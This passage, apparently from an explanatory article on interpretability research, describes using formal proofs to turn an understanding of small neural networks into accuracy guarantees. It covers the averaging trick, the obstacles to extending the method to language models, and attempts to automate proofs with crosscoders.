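The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to find by observation if the argument is right about the network's structure. Gross and colleagues compared 102 versions of the proof and found that those that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter.

The averaging trick shows how understanding a model can improve a guarantee about it without making the proof longer. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. The parts are 10 and 0 when y = 0, and 0 and 10 when y = 1, so the sum is always 10. But taking the worst value of each part separately guarantees only a total of 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can add its average for each y to the first part before looking for the worst case. This gives 10 for both values of y and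 leaves almost nothing of the second part to bound separately. In the networks, the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

Proof length could therefore measure how much calculation understanding replaces. Someone who knows nothing about a network has to run every input, and each fact they learn about its mechanism may let them skip some of that work. The strength of the guarantee also matters, because a very short proof is enough to show that accuracy is at least 0%. At a fixed length, guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the simple description more closely, so the method also detects when an explanation is only roughly true.

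A person doesn't follow every step of these proofs. Each proof combines a general argument about all networks of this design with a calculation on one network's weights. A mathematician can check the argument, but a computer does the calculation, because even two million operations would take about four months by hand without sleep. Working out a single prediction from one of these networks by hand takes about 9,500 multiplications, each followed by an addition, or about 26 hours of work. That would give the network's answer for one list but almost no information about its accuracy.

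### Why the proofs haven't reached language models

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is small parts of a network that have no apparent structure. Suppose ten such parts can each shift a score by up to 1 in either direction, and the right answer leads by 5. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 3, so the network is nearly always right. A proof that doesn't account for how the shifts combine has to allow for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that any answer is correct. When Gross and colleagues approximated three stages of the attention calculation separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

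They suggest that future work could describe what typically happens instead of what must happen. ARC, which funded their work, later did this with *AlgZoo* by asking for accurate estimates instead of proofs. An estimate doesn't have to assume that all the errors point the same way, but it doesn't rule that out either, so it provides no guarantee.

Others have used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. It turns earlier explanations of these networks and a new one into proofs, and the new one gives tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can be applied to an explanation of a network's mechanism no matter how researchers arrived at it.

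So far, people have had to write a proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with crosscoders, tools that describe the internal numbers of many layers at once as combinations of a shared set of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The procedure treats each neuron as if one feature controlled it and counts the influence of the other features as error. In experiments on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at a neuron usually accounted for only about 30% of the total influence. A new training penalty raised this to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder described the model. The method can then give a meaningful guarantee for part of a single layer, but by the end of the network the errors are too large to guarantee anything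 about the whole model.
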